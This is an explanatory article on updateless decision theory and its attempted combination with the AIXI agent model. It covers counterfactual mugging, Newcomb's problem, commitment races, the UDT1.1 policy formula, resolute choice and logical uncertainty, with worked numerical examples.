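# Updateless decision theory: commitments, commitment races and the attempt to combine it with AIXI

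## What updateless decision theory and AIXI are

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent carries out the plan that looked best before it had observed anything, even when its later observations would lead an ordinary reasoner to change plans. The theory grew out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong, and its founding text is Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). AIXI is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. It initially assumes only that some computer program could generate its surroundings, and it narrows down the candidate programs as it gains experience.

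An updateless agent always chooses using its initial beliefs, so those beliefs need to cover any world it might encounter. AIXI's initial beliefs cover every computable world, which makes combining the two attractive. But AIXI updates its beliefs at every step, and agents that do this sometimes make choices that their earlier selves would have given up some utility to prevent.

### Expected utility, policies and commitments

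The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not bother. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes (numbers for how good they are), each multiplied by the outcome's probability given the act.

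Some invented numbers make this concrete. Passing is worth 100 to the student, and an evening of study costs him 20. The exam may be easy or hard. He passes an easy one for certain if he studies and nine times in ten if he rests; he passes a hard one eight times in ten if he studies and once in ten if he rests. The expected utilities are then:

| | Easy exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 100 − 20 = 80 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
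| Rest | 90 | 10 |

At first he thinks the two kinds of exam are equally likely. Under this prior, studying has an expected utility of 70 and resting 50. Then a friend who took the same exam that morning tells him it was easy. Updating means replacing his prior with probabilities conditional on her report. If he updates and trusts her completely, he becomes certain that the exam is easy, and resting now has an expected utility of 90 and studying 80.

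He could also have chosen a policy before she spoke. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation he might make, so with two possible reports and two actions he has four to choose from. Studying if she calls the paper hard and resting if she calls it easy has an expected value of (60 + 90) / 2 = 75 under the prior. Always studying has an expected value of 70, always resting 50, and studying only if she calls the paper easy 45. Under the best policy, he does the same thing he would have done by updating on her report.

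In most of life, choosing the best action for each report also gives the best policy. The value of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible report, and in these cases the term for "easy" depends only on what he does on hearing "easy", so he can maximize each term separately. This can fail when a term also depends on what he *would* do on hearing the other report, as in the case that gave rise to UDT.

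A commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that holds even when breaking it would then be beneficial. For example, a student commits to staying in by giving his shoes to his flatmate at five o'clock to keep until midnight. When friends come by at nine, he can't go out with them, even though he would very much like to.

### Newcomb's problem and dynamic inconsistency

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick presented a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

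Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent ranks each act by its expected utility conditional on performing it, so it treats the act partly as evidence about how the world already is. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking only the opaque box has an expected payoff of $990,000 and taking both has one of $11,000, so the agent takes one. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent counts only what the act would cause. The agent can't change a prediction that has already been made, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so the agent takes both.

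People who take one box end up richer, and critics count this against CDT. Its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a compromise in which a rational person would prepare by cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still irrational at the time of the choice. The compromise is coherent, but it requires the agent to train himself to do something he considers a mistake.

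An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it wants beforehand to do something it will later refuse to do. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki entry, defines this more precisely as sometimes strictly preferring, when offered the chance to commit early, a different choice from the one the agent would make in the moment. For example, someone may plan in the evening to get up early, then prefer ten more minutes of sleep when the alarm rings. Behavioural economists model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's appeal changes disproportionately as it draws near. Such a person may find $100 in one week as good as $200 in two weeks, yet much prefer the $200 when both payments are a year further off. Discounting by a constant proportion for each week of delay removes this conflict.

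It does not remove every conflict, because an agent can also change its mind through what it learns. The wiki classifies both CDT and EDT as dynamically inconsistent for this second reason.

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision rule is at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot make binding commitments. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) described such agents, whom standard decision theory leads to disaster through a series of choices. They defended the theory, arguing that this is not a flaw in the rule. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. Much of the case for UDT depends on Meacham being right, because if these agents lack only a way to commit themselves, they need better commitment devices and not a new decision rule.

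### The origin of updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory was prompted by a problem in which the agent has no chance to use a commitment device. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* asked LessWrong readers to imagine Omega, a trustworthy being that can predict their decisions. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would hand over the $100 after tails. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it can't commit to paying beforehand. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of $4,950, but after tails, paying only loses $100. A commenter on the post pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar problem in 2007, devised by Joshua Von Korff.

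Dai's post followed in August. LessWrong members had been discussing a "timeless decision theory" that the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had not yet published, and Dai assembled an alternative from the forum's ideas and some of his own. In his formulation, the agent is a program that has its own source code S. It receives an input X, which holds all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. The physical world is also a program, or one of several candidate programs, and it runs S somewhere inside itself. For each possible Y, the agent works out how all of these programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. Dai left open how an agent could know such things about programs, and assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities.

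The agent never updates in this procedure. It uses the input X to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, not to rule out the worlds that X contradicts. Dai lets the agent ignore a program only if the program never runs S on X and does not depend on the answer in some other way. In Nesov's problem, the world where the coin fell the other way fails the second condition because Omega's payment there depends on what S would return on X, so that world stays in the sum at its full weight.

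In problems without this feature, the same procedure gives the same results as ordinary learning. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best output is always the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. The agent outputs 4/9 without revising its prior, because the policy with the highest average score over all possible orders of drawing gives that output after one red ball.

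The name "updateless decision theory" came later. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the second version, UDT1.1, to February 2010. In that version, Dai's agent optimises its whole policy at once instead of one action at a time. The same timeline traces the idea of choosing whole policies to the philosopher Gauthier in 1994.

Choosing a policy is also not enough. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two changes that an agent must make to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act. It must select a decision rule instead of a single decision, and it must stop conditioning on its observations. An agent that makes only the first change still keeps its $100, because once it conditions on tails, the policy of paying after tails is certain to lose money.

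*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent that makes both changes can still do everything an updating agent does, because one of its available policies always imitates an agent that conditions on its observations. An updating agent can't always imitate an updateless one. The argument is good, but it evaluates every policy by the prior, and a policy based on a carelessly chosen prior may serve the agent badly in the world it actually meets. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. This is why an agent whose prior includes every computable situation is of interest.

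### How AIXI chooses

AIXI interacts with its environment in numbered cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a<sub>k</sub>*, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation *o<sub>k</sub>* (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward *r<sub>k</sub>*. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy assigns an action to every possible history. AIXI aims to collect as much reward as it can by the end of its lifetime, cycle *m*.

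AIXI does not know what environment it is in, so it treats every program *q* that turns actions into percepts as a candidate. A program of ℓ(*q*) bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, so a ten-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program gets about one in a million. This weighting is called the universal prior and goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. It gives every computable environment some weight, with more for the simple ones.

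Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of the agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that, given the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>m</sub>*, produce exactly the percepts *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> to *o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>*. This total is the weight of one complete course of events, and the square bracket is the reward still to come in it. The alternating sums and maxima in the middle go through the future cycles in order, averaging over the percepts that might arrive and assuming that AIXI will pick the best action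 at each later cycle. The arg max at the front selects the action with the highest result. AIXI therefore takes the action that leads to the most future reward on average, over all the programs that fit everything seen so far, with shorter programs counting for more.

A toy case has only three programs, of three, four and five bits, with weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The first percept contradicts the three-bit program, leaving the other two with 2/3 and 1/3 of the remaining weight. The four-bit program gives a reward of 1 for pressing a left button and nothing for pressing the right, and the five-bit program does the reverse. Pressing left has an expected reward of 2/3, so AIXI presses left. If no reward comes, the four-bit program is ruled out too, and AIXI presses right from then on.

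Striking out programs in this way is how AIXI updates, and it does so in every cycle. More recent papers express the same thing through a mixture. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define a mixture environment ξ, in which the probability of any series of percepts *e*, given the actions *a*, is a weighted average over all candidate environments ν:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

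AIXI is then the optimal policy in ξ. The candidates may now involve chance. The weight *w*(ν) is usually 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>, where *K*(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν.

Such an agent can be expected to learn because, whatever happens, ξ gives it at least *w*(μ) times the probability that the true environment μ gives it, so the true environment can never be ruled out. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* reports that for pure prediction the forecasts of ξ therefore converge on those of μ with probability 1, and that an analogous proof covers the case where the agent acts. Good forecasts along the path actually taken don't guarantee good choices, though. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments,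 weighted by the universal prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment.

AIXI's behaviour then depends heavily on the prior, and the universal prior has many versions because program lengths vary with the machine *U*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that AIXI never comes to act optimally under some of these versions. One can choose the prior's weights so that AIXI follows a given mediocre policy forever, provided that policy does not do too badly in the true environment.

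### What AIXI cannot compute or represent

No computer can run AIXI, because the formula requires the output of every program, including those that never finish. Hutter's 2012 article describes AIXI's actions as "limit-computable", meaning that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, although nobody could tell when it had settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) corrected this, showing that by default AIXI is not even limit-computable. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and although either would then do, it is very hard to find out whether they are tied. Second, when AIXI has an infinite future, the usual definition of value conditions on surviving forever, which makes the calculation harder still. Leike and Hutter avoided both problems by changing the definition of value and accepting an agent that comes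 within a small margin of the best. That agent is limit-computable, so programmers can at least approximate it.

AIXI considers only computable environments, and it is not computable itself, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. As Genewein and colleagues note, it cannot regard itself as part of the world it is learning about, or consider that another AIXI might exist there. It is separate from its environment, sending it actions and receiving percepts from it.

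### Two difficulties

Two updateless agents can make commitments that conflict. In an example from the LessWrong wiki's entry, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and Bob steals a little. Under CDT, Alice should now let it go, since revenge would only leave her worse off, and a Bob who foresees this has no reason to fear her. If Alice is updateless, she carries out the threat, which can be a sensible policy as long as Bob is unlikely to steal from people who carry out threats. But Bob might also be updateless and follow a policy of stealing whatever Alice threatens him over, on the theory that she will see the threat won't deter him and never adopt it. If each settles on a policy expecting the other to give way, Bob steals, Alice beats him, and both end up worse off than if neither had committed.

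The other difficulty is that AIXI's candidate programs take as input only the actions AIXI actually performs, while Omega's payment after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails. A program in AIXI's prior can have Omega pay everyone after heads, or nobody, but it cannot make the payment depend on AIXI's policy, and it cannot simulate AIXI to find out what that policy is. So having AIXI fix its whole policy at the start and never update again would not help. Under the universal prior as it stands, handing over the $100 after tails changes nothing in the world where the coin came up heads, so AIXI would keep its money.

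## How an updateless agent handles commitments

An updateless agent whose prior does let Omega's payment depend on its policy hands over the $100, without having promised anything. It follows a procedure with four steps:

1. List every available policy.
2. Compute the expected utility of each policy by the prior.
3. Keep the policy with the highest expected utility.
4. Look up the action that this policy assigns to what the agent has actually observed, and take it.

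The agent uses its observation only at the last step. By then it has already decided what to do in every case, so it never reconsiders whether to pay the $100.

### The UDT1.1 formula

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, puts both versions of Dai's theory into symbols. In UDT1.1, the later version, the agent carries out the policy

$$f^* = \arg\max_{f}\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *f* is a policy. The candidate worlds are programs, as in Dai's original post, and *E* is a list containing, for each program, a complete history of what happens when it runs. *U*(*E*) is the utility of the whole list, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would run exactly as in *E* if the agent carried out *f*. For any one policy these probabilities add up to 1, so the sum in the formula is the expected utility of *f*, and the arg max is the policy with the highest expected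 utility.

*U* includes the prior probabilities of the worlds. If the agent thinks two worlds are equally likely, *U*(*E*) is the average of the utilities of their two histories. *M* separately covers uncertainty about how a program would run if the agent followed a given policy. It stands for Dai's "mathematical intuition", and McAllister's version does not specify how much of the programs' code this intuition has access to.

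The formula does not depend on the input the agent has received, so, as McAllister points out, an agent that remembers *f*\* never has to calculate another expected utility. But the initial calculation is enormous. An agent with two possible actions and ten bits of input has 1,024 possible inputs and therefore 2<sup>1,024</sup> policies, a number with 309 digits. The formula defines the best policy, but a real agent would need a cleverer way to find it.

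### Counterfactual mugging, step by step

Nesov's problem is small enough to do by hand. There are two world programs, one for heads and one for tails, each with a prior probability of 1/2. Only one input calls for a decision, namely Omega's request after tails, so there are two policies. With utility measured in dollars and an Omega that never errs, they compare as follows:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected utility by the prior |
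|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 10,000 | −100 | 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updating agent that sees tails leaves the heads payoff out of its calculation. Paying is then worth −100 and refusing 0, so it refuses. An updateless agent that sees tails still pays, because the weights it gives the two worlds never change, as the pseudonymous LessWrong writer cousin_it explains in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010).

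Paying can still be the better policy if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose its predictions are right 90 per cent of the time. Given heads, *M* then assigns probability 0.9 to the histories in which an agent whose policy is to pay receives the $10,000, and 0.1 to those in which it receives nothing. The expected value of paying is $4,500 − $50 = $4,450. The expected value of refusing is $500, because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Paying is the better policy whenever Omega is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

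Nesov closed off some easier reasons for paying. *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying is worthless to it. The coin is also deterministic, in the sense that it falls the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics allow, so there is no appreciable crowd of other selves collecting the $10,000. (If a mathematical fact settles the toss, it becomes less clear what the agent should count as not yet knowing.)

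The result depends on what else is in the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet one of the two and assigns No-mega a prior probability of *p*. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. An updateless agent that began with a *p* of 40 per cent would refuse Omega even after meeting it, because it cannot drop No-mega from its calculations as an updating agent would.

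### Why Dai replaced UDT1

In Dai's first version, UDT1, the agent takes the input *X* it has received and compares single outputs *Y*:

$$Y^* = \arg\max_{Y}\sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

*M* is now the probability that the programs would run as in *E* if the agent returned *Y* on input *X*. This doesn't change the result in counterfactual mugging, because the agent makes a decision on only one input there. Choosing an output therefore amounts to choosing a policy, and a UDT1 agent pays too.

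Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input separately would always produce the best overall policy. Then he found an exception. Omega makes two copies of the agent and tells one that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing.

A UDT1 agent that reads the number 1 has to work out what its choice implies about copy 2. Perhaps choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B then implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. Or perhaps choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, and choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options then appear to earn $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

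A UDT1.1 agent puts its number aside and compares whole policies:

| Action on reading "1" | Action on reading "2" | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, for example by taking the one earlier in the list. Each copy looks up its own number only after choosing the policy. Copy 1 finds A and copy 2 finds B.

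UDT1 would also succeed if its mathematical intuition happened to treat copy 1 as certain to choose A and copy 2 as certain to choose B. Copy 1 would then expect $10 from choosing A and nothing from choosing B, and copy 2 would expect the opposite. But the theory doesn't provide such an intuition, and picking one because it gives the right answer assumes the problem is already solved.

UDT1 can also settle on a mediocre policy when a better one is available. In a variant from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if it would have asked for a different amount after the opposite result. Suppose a UDT1 agent is 80 per cent sure that its counterpart, the version of itself that sees the opposite result, asks for $10 whatever the agent does. Asking for $10 then has an expected value of $8, and asking for $20 has an expected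 value of $4, so the agent asks for $10. Its counterpart reasons the same way, which confirms what both expected. A UDT1.1 agent compares the policies "always ask for $10" and "always ask for $20", chooses the second and gets $20.

Dai's repair works because all the copies run the same program and have the same goals. He did not think it extended to agents with different programs and goals, and he suspected that the general problem might have no solution of this kind.

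### Binding oneself in advance

A more familiar way to keep a commitment is to attach a penalty to breaking it. *Counterfactual Mugging* gives the example of someone who knew about the game beforehand and could sign a contract with a third party under which he loses $1,000 if he refuses Omega. After tails, paying would cost him $100 and refusing would cost him $1,000, so he would pay even though he updates. Before the toss, such a contract is worth up to $4,950 to him.

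In general, an updating agent that is free to bind itself makes the commitments that raise its expected utility by the beliefs it holds at the time. Which commitments those are depends on the date, and on whether the agent counts only what its choice causes or also what its choice is evidence for. The wiki entry works this out for counterfactual mugging, on the assumption that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running the copy:

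| When the agent can commit to paying | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Commits | Commits |
| After the scan, before it learns the result of the toss | Declines | Commits |
| After it learns that the coin fell tails | Declines | Declines |

Before the scan, a commitment changes what Omega will find, and so it helps to cause the payment. Once Omega has its copy, the causal agent can no longer influence the prediction, and committing just means an even chance of losing $100. The evidential agent still sees its own decision as a sign of what the copy will do, which makes committing attractive until it learns that the coin fell tails. (An evidential agent need not see its decision that way; the entry treats this as part of the usual set-up.)

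In Nesov's problem, the agent first hears of the game when it is already in the situation shown in the bottom row of the table. It could have prepared only by making a blanket commitment earlier to do whatever it would have been best to commit to. This might work rather well for a human, since presumably nobody has scanned him yet. But a causal agent has no reason to extend the commitment to predictions made before the commitment, because honouring it in those cases would only make the agent worse off. An evidential agent that can rewrite its own program does better, and is discussed later as a rival to UDT.

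The agent would also have to work out, each time, what it would have been best to commit to, which an updateless agent does anyway. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such an agent as acting as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all in advance. Its behaviour therefore does not depend on when the toss happens or when the agent first took an interest in decision theory.

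This means an updateless agent doesn't need precommitment to control itself, though it may still need it to convince other people. An updateless tenant, for example, will probably still have to sign a lease, because a landlord can't foresee, as Omega can, that the agent will pay.

### Resolute choice

Philosophers have long discussed whether a rational person can stick to a plan without any such device. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes someone who wants a comfortable retirement and can have one by often saving small amounts while she is young. Any single contribution would make only a trivial difference, so each time she would rather spend the money and leave the saving to her future selves. As a result she never saves, even though all of her selves would prefer each saving a little to none saving at all.

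A procrastinator who wants to save could have her bank move the money automatically. But Andreou points out that a suitable device may be hard to find or get, and that a serious procrastinator may also put off setting one up. The alternative is resoluteness, a willingness to stick to a plan even when you believe it conflicts with your present preferences. If a rational person can be resolute, she can save because she decided to, and may not need penalties to make her do it.

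Resolute choosers and updateless agents both decline to reconsider a question merely because their situation has changed. But the resolute saver has actually made a plan, and some of the arguments for resoluteness that Andreou surveys depend on this, since they defend the rationality of not reconsidering a decision one has already made. The person facing Omega has made no earlier decision. He has to act on a plan he would have made had he known about the game, which requires considerably more than resoluteness. Meacham's cohesive decision theory meets this stronger requirement, because an agent following it does what it would have bound itself to do. It is probably the closest thing to UDT in academic philosophy.

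Bermúdez (2010) identifies a weakness in resolute choice that UDT inherits. He argues that resolute choice looks compelling from a perspective that could not guide action. In counterfactual mugging, the case for paying is strong before the coin toss, but the agent has to act after the coin lands tails. By then, the calculation that recommended paying describes a bet the agent knows it has lost.

### Is it irrational to pay?

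Many philosophers think an updateless agent's choices can be plainly irrational. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, states this complaint well, though his target is functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An FDT agent considers what would happen if the theory recommended each act, not just what would happen if the agent performed it. In Schwarz's example, a man can save himself from ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the man is certain never to face a similar situation again. Under FDT he refuses, because blackmailers tend to leave people who refuse alone. Schwarz finds this insane, because the man is already facing a blackmailer: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He thinks that how someone got into a situation is generally irrelevant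 to what that person should do in it.

A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the cases in which FDT does badly rarely arise. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never approaches an agent that would refuse to pay, and one who predicts very well seldom does. This reply may work for blackmail, but it fails for counterfactual mugging, which Schwarz does not discuss. Omega asks for the $100 whenever the coin lands tails, whether or not the agent would pay. Agents that pay therefore lose $100 half the time, even if Omega predicts perfectly. Anyone who defends paying has to argue that an agent that knows the coin landed tails should still give weight to the money it would have received if the coin had landed heads.

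The usual defence of paying is that payers do better overall. If a thousand payers each play Nesov's game once and 500 of the coins land heads, the payers gain $5,000,000 and lose $50,000. A thousand refusers get nothing. Schwarz accepts that selfish agents often do better on average under FDT than under causal decision theory. But he prefers to take each decision problem as given, however it came about, and compare how the theories do in it. Among people Omega has asked for money, every refuser is $100 better off than every payer. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one, and that neither side can establish its verdict from neutral premises.

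Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. Before the toss, everyone would prefer to be a payer, and Schwarz doesn't dispute this. But the averages don't give someone who has seen tails a reason to act on a preference from before the toss, which is the gap that Bermúdez describes. The gap doesn't arise for a person writing an agent's program in advance, because she is choosing before the toss. Dai posed his problem this way, by asking what program the agent should be.

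Schwarz says that even an engineer in that position might reject FDT, because somebody might be out to punish agents that use it. The engineer could also get much of the benefit by giving a causal agent different desires. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer under causal decision theory too, and Schwarz would build such agents for a world like ours. To make a causal agent pay Omega by the same method, the engineer would have to make it want to honour bargains it never struck, and value doing so at more than $100.

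In another reply to Schwarz, a LessWrong user called dxu argued that the person facing the blackmailer might be hypothetical, a version of himself that someone else is reasoning about. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version. The idea is easier to understand if Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation. When Omega asks for the money, the agent may be the real one after tails, or a simulated one that Omega is running after heads to find out what the real one would have done. If it thinks these equally likely and cares about what the real agent ends up with, paying is worth half of −$100 plus half of $10,000, which is $4,950 again. An updating agent could accept this argument, and *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential agents can reach UDT's conclusion in this way. But they then pay because they are unsure whether they are real or simulated, so the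 argument no longer applies if Omega predicts without simulating anybody. An updateless agent still pays in that case.

Defenders of paying have a stronger argument in a symmetrical version of the game, where paying leaves the agent better off every time, not just on average. Omega asks for $100 however the coin falls, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the opposite result. An agent that pays after either result ends up with $9,900 every time, while one that always refuses gets nothing. However, an agent that doesn't care about worlds it knows to be unreal may also pay in this version. It may reason that it would surely decide the same way after either result, so paying now makes it likely that it would have paid after the other one. This reasoning is less secure if Omega asks for $200 after tails and $100 after heads, because the two situations are no longer exact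 mirror images.

The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a case that supports the opposite conclusion. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one costs $100 and the left one is free. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in the left box if he predicted that the agent would take the right one on seeing a bomb. The agent sees a bomb in the left box. Judged by the prior, a policy of taking the left box even then is almost certain to save $100, with a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. Unless it values its life at more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars, an updateless agent takes the left box and dies. The calculation has the same form as in counterfactual mugging, so anyone who accepts paying $100 there needs a reason to reject taking the left box here.

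Schwarz also raises a technical objection that bears on the term *M*(*f*, *E*). An agent's program determines which policy it carries out, so it is mathematically false that the program carries out any other policy. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so an agent that reasoned this way could prove both that refusing Omega would earn it $10,000 and that refusing would earn it nothing. Schwarz knows of no good theory of what would be the case if a mathematical falsehood were true. Dai's mathematical intuition avoids the contradiction by assigning probabilities to the consequences of each policy before the agent knows which one it will choose. An updateless agent therefore has to be ignorant of at least one mathematical fact, the output of its own program.

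## Deciding which facts to ignore, and from how early

The updateless rule is incomplete until someone specifies the beliefs by which the agent judges its policies. An agent's beliefs keep changing from its first moment onwards, and the best policy by Monday's beliefs may look foolish by Tuesday's, so the designer has to pick a moment whose beliefs the agent will use. The choice looks obvious in Nesov's problem, because everyone agrees on the chance of heads before the toss. The designer also has to decide whether the agent should disregard only what it has seen since the chosen moment, or also what it has worked out.

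### Before creation, at creation or later

Suppose Omega tosses its coin on Monday. Programmers learn on Tuesday that it landed tails, and on Wednesday they switch on an agent that Omega will ask for $100. The agent pays if it judges policies by beliefs from before the toss, but refuses if it judges them by what its programmers believed on Wednesday, because they already knew the coin had landed tails.

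One argument for paying Omega was that someone who writes the agent's program before the coin toss would make it pay. Programmers who write it after the toss have no reason to do so unless they are updateless themselves. The argument therefore supports a starting point at the agent's creation, but no earlier.

An earlier start helps if the agent's existence depends on its policy. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent whose creator wanted flowers planted, and ran the agent only after reading its code and finding that it would plant them. Planting is a chore for the agent, though better than never existing. Suppose the agent values existing without planting at 10, existing and planting at 7, and not existing at 0. An agent that takes its existence for granted compares 10 with 7 and doesn't plant, so a creator who foresees this never runs it. An agent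 whose starting beliefs leave its existence open compares a policy of planting, worth 7, with a policy of not planting, worth 0, so it plants.

But an agent has no beliefs before it exists, so its designer must supply a prior. This prior has to cover creators who might have existed but didn't, and if it gives them enough weight, the agent will act to please them.

The designer could instead let the agent learn some basic facts before it stops updating. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) use "time 0" for the moment from which the agent takes its beliefs, which in their main example is the beginning of a game. By then the agent may have a fairly accurate picture of the world, but it gives up every bargain that depends on its not knowing something it has already learned, such as the result of Monday's toss. Starting later also gives other agents time to commit first,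 which pressures everyone to start early.

An early start need not cost much if the prior is sensible. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. The agent watches some practice tosses, and then Omega makes the real one. If the coin lands on the losing side, Omega asks for $10. If it lands on the winning side, Omega pays $100, depending on what the agent would have done after a loss. There are two versions:

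- In Version A, Omega considers what the agent would have done after the same practice tosses. The best policy is to pay only if those tosses put the chance of losing below 10/11. If all of ten practice tosses land on the losing side, the chance is 11/12, and the agent refuses.
- In Version B, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of handing over the $10, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The best policy is now to pay whatever the practice tosses show.

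The updateless agent therefore takes the practice tosses into account exactly when Omega does. Nobody has to tell it which facts to use, because it works out the right policy from its prior. This requires a reasonable prior, which an agent that has barely begun to think may not have.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Some of what an agent doesn't know is mathematical. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) opens with the question of what the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is. A sensible person betting on it would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10. But the answer follows from the definition of pi, and ordinary probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it is certain of. The correct digit must therefore have probability 1 and the others 0, which doesn't help someone who can't do the calculation. This kind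 of ignorance is called logical uncertainty, although Demski and colleagues now prefer "computational uncertainty".

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post that builds on a problem of Dai's, discusses a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. Omega picks a distant digit that the agent has not computed. An even digit counts as tails and an odd digit as heads, and the payments are unchanged. By the time Omega asks for payment, the agent has enough computing power to check the digit, which is even.

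| Agent | Probability it gives to "even" | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the digit and updates | 1 | −$100 | $0 | Refuses |
| Ignores the digit | 1/2 | $4,950 | $0 | Pays |

A logically updateless agent, like the one in the second row, chooses as if it had not yet worked out certain mathematical facts. Those facts can include the outputs of other agents' programs, which matters a great deal when agents try to predict one another.

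To argue for paying, the post describes an AI that can't compute the digit and has to write a successor that can. The AI keeps whatever the successor earns. In Omega's game, the AI only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked. Deciding that it pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI willing to bet on digits of pi would take that bet, so it would write a successor that pays even when it can see a proof that the digit is even. An AI that would itself refuse in that position is dynamically inconsistent.

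The conclusion is harder to accept than it was for a coin, because an even digit of pi, unlike a coin that fell tails, could not have turned out otherwise. To the successor, Omega seems to be demanding $100 on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4.

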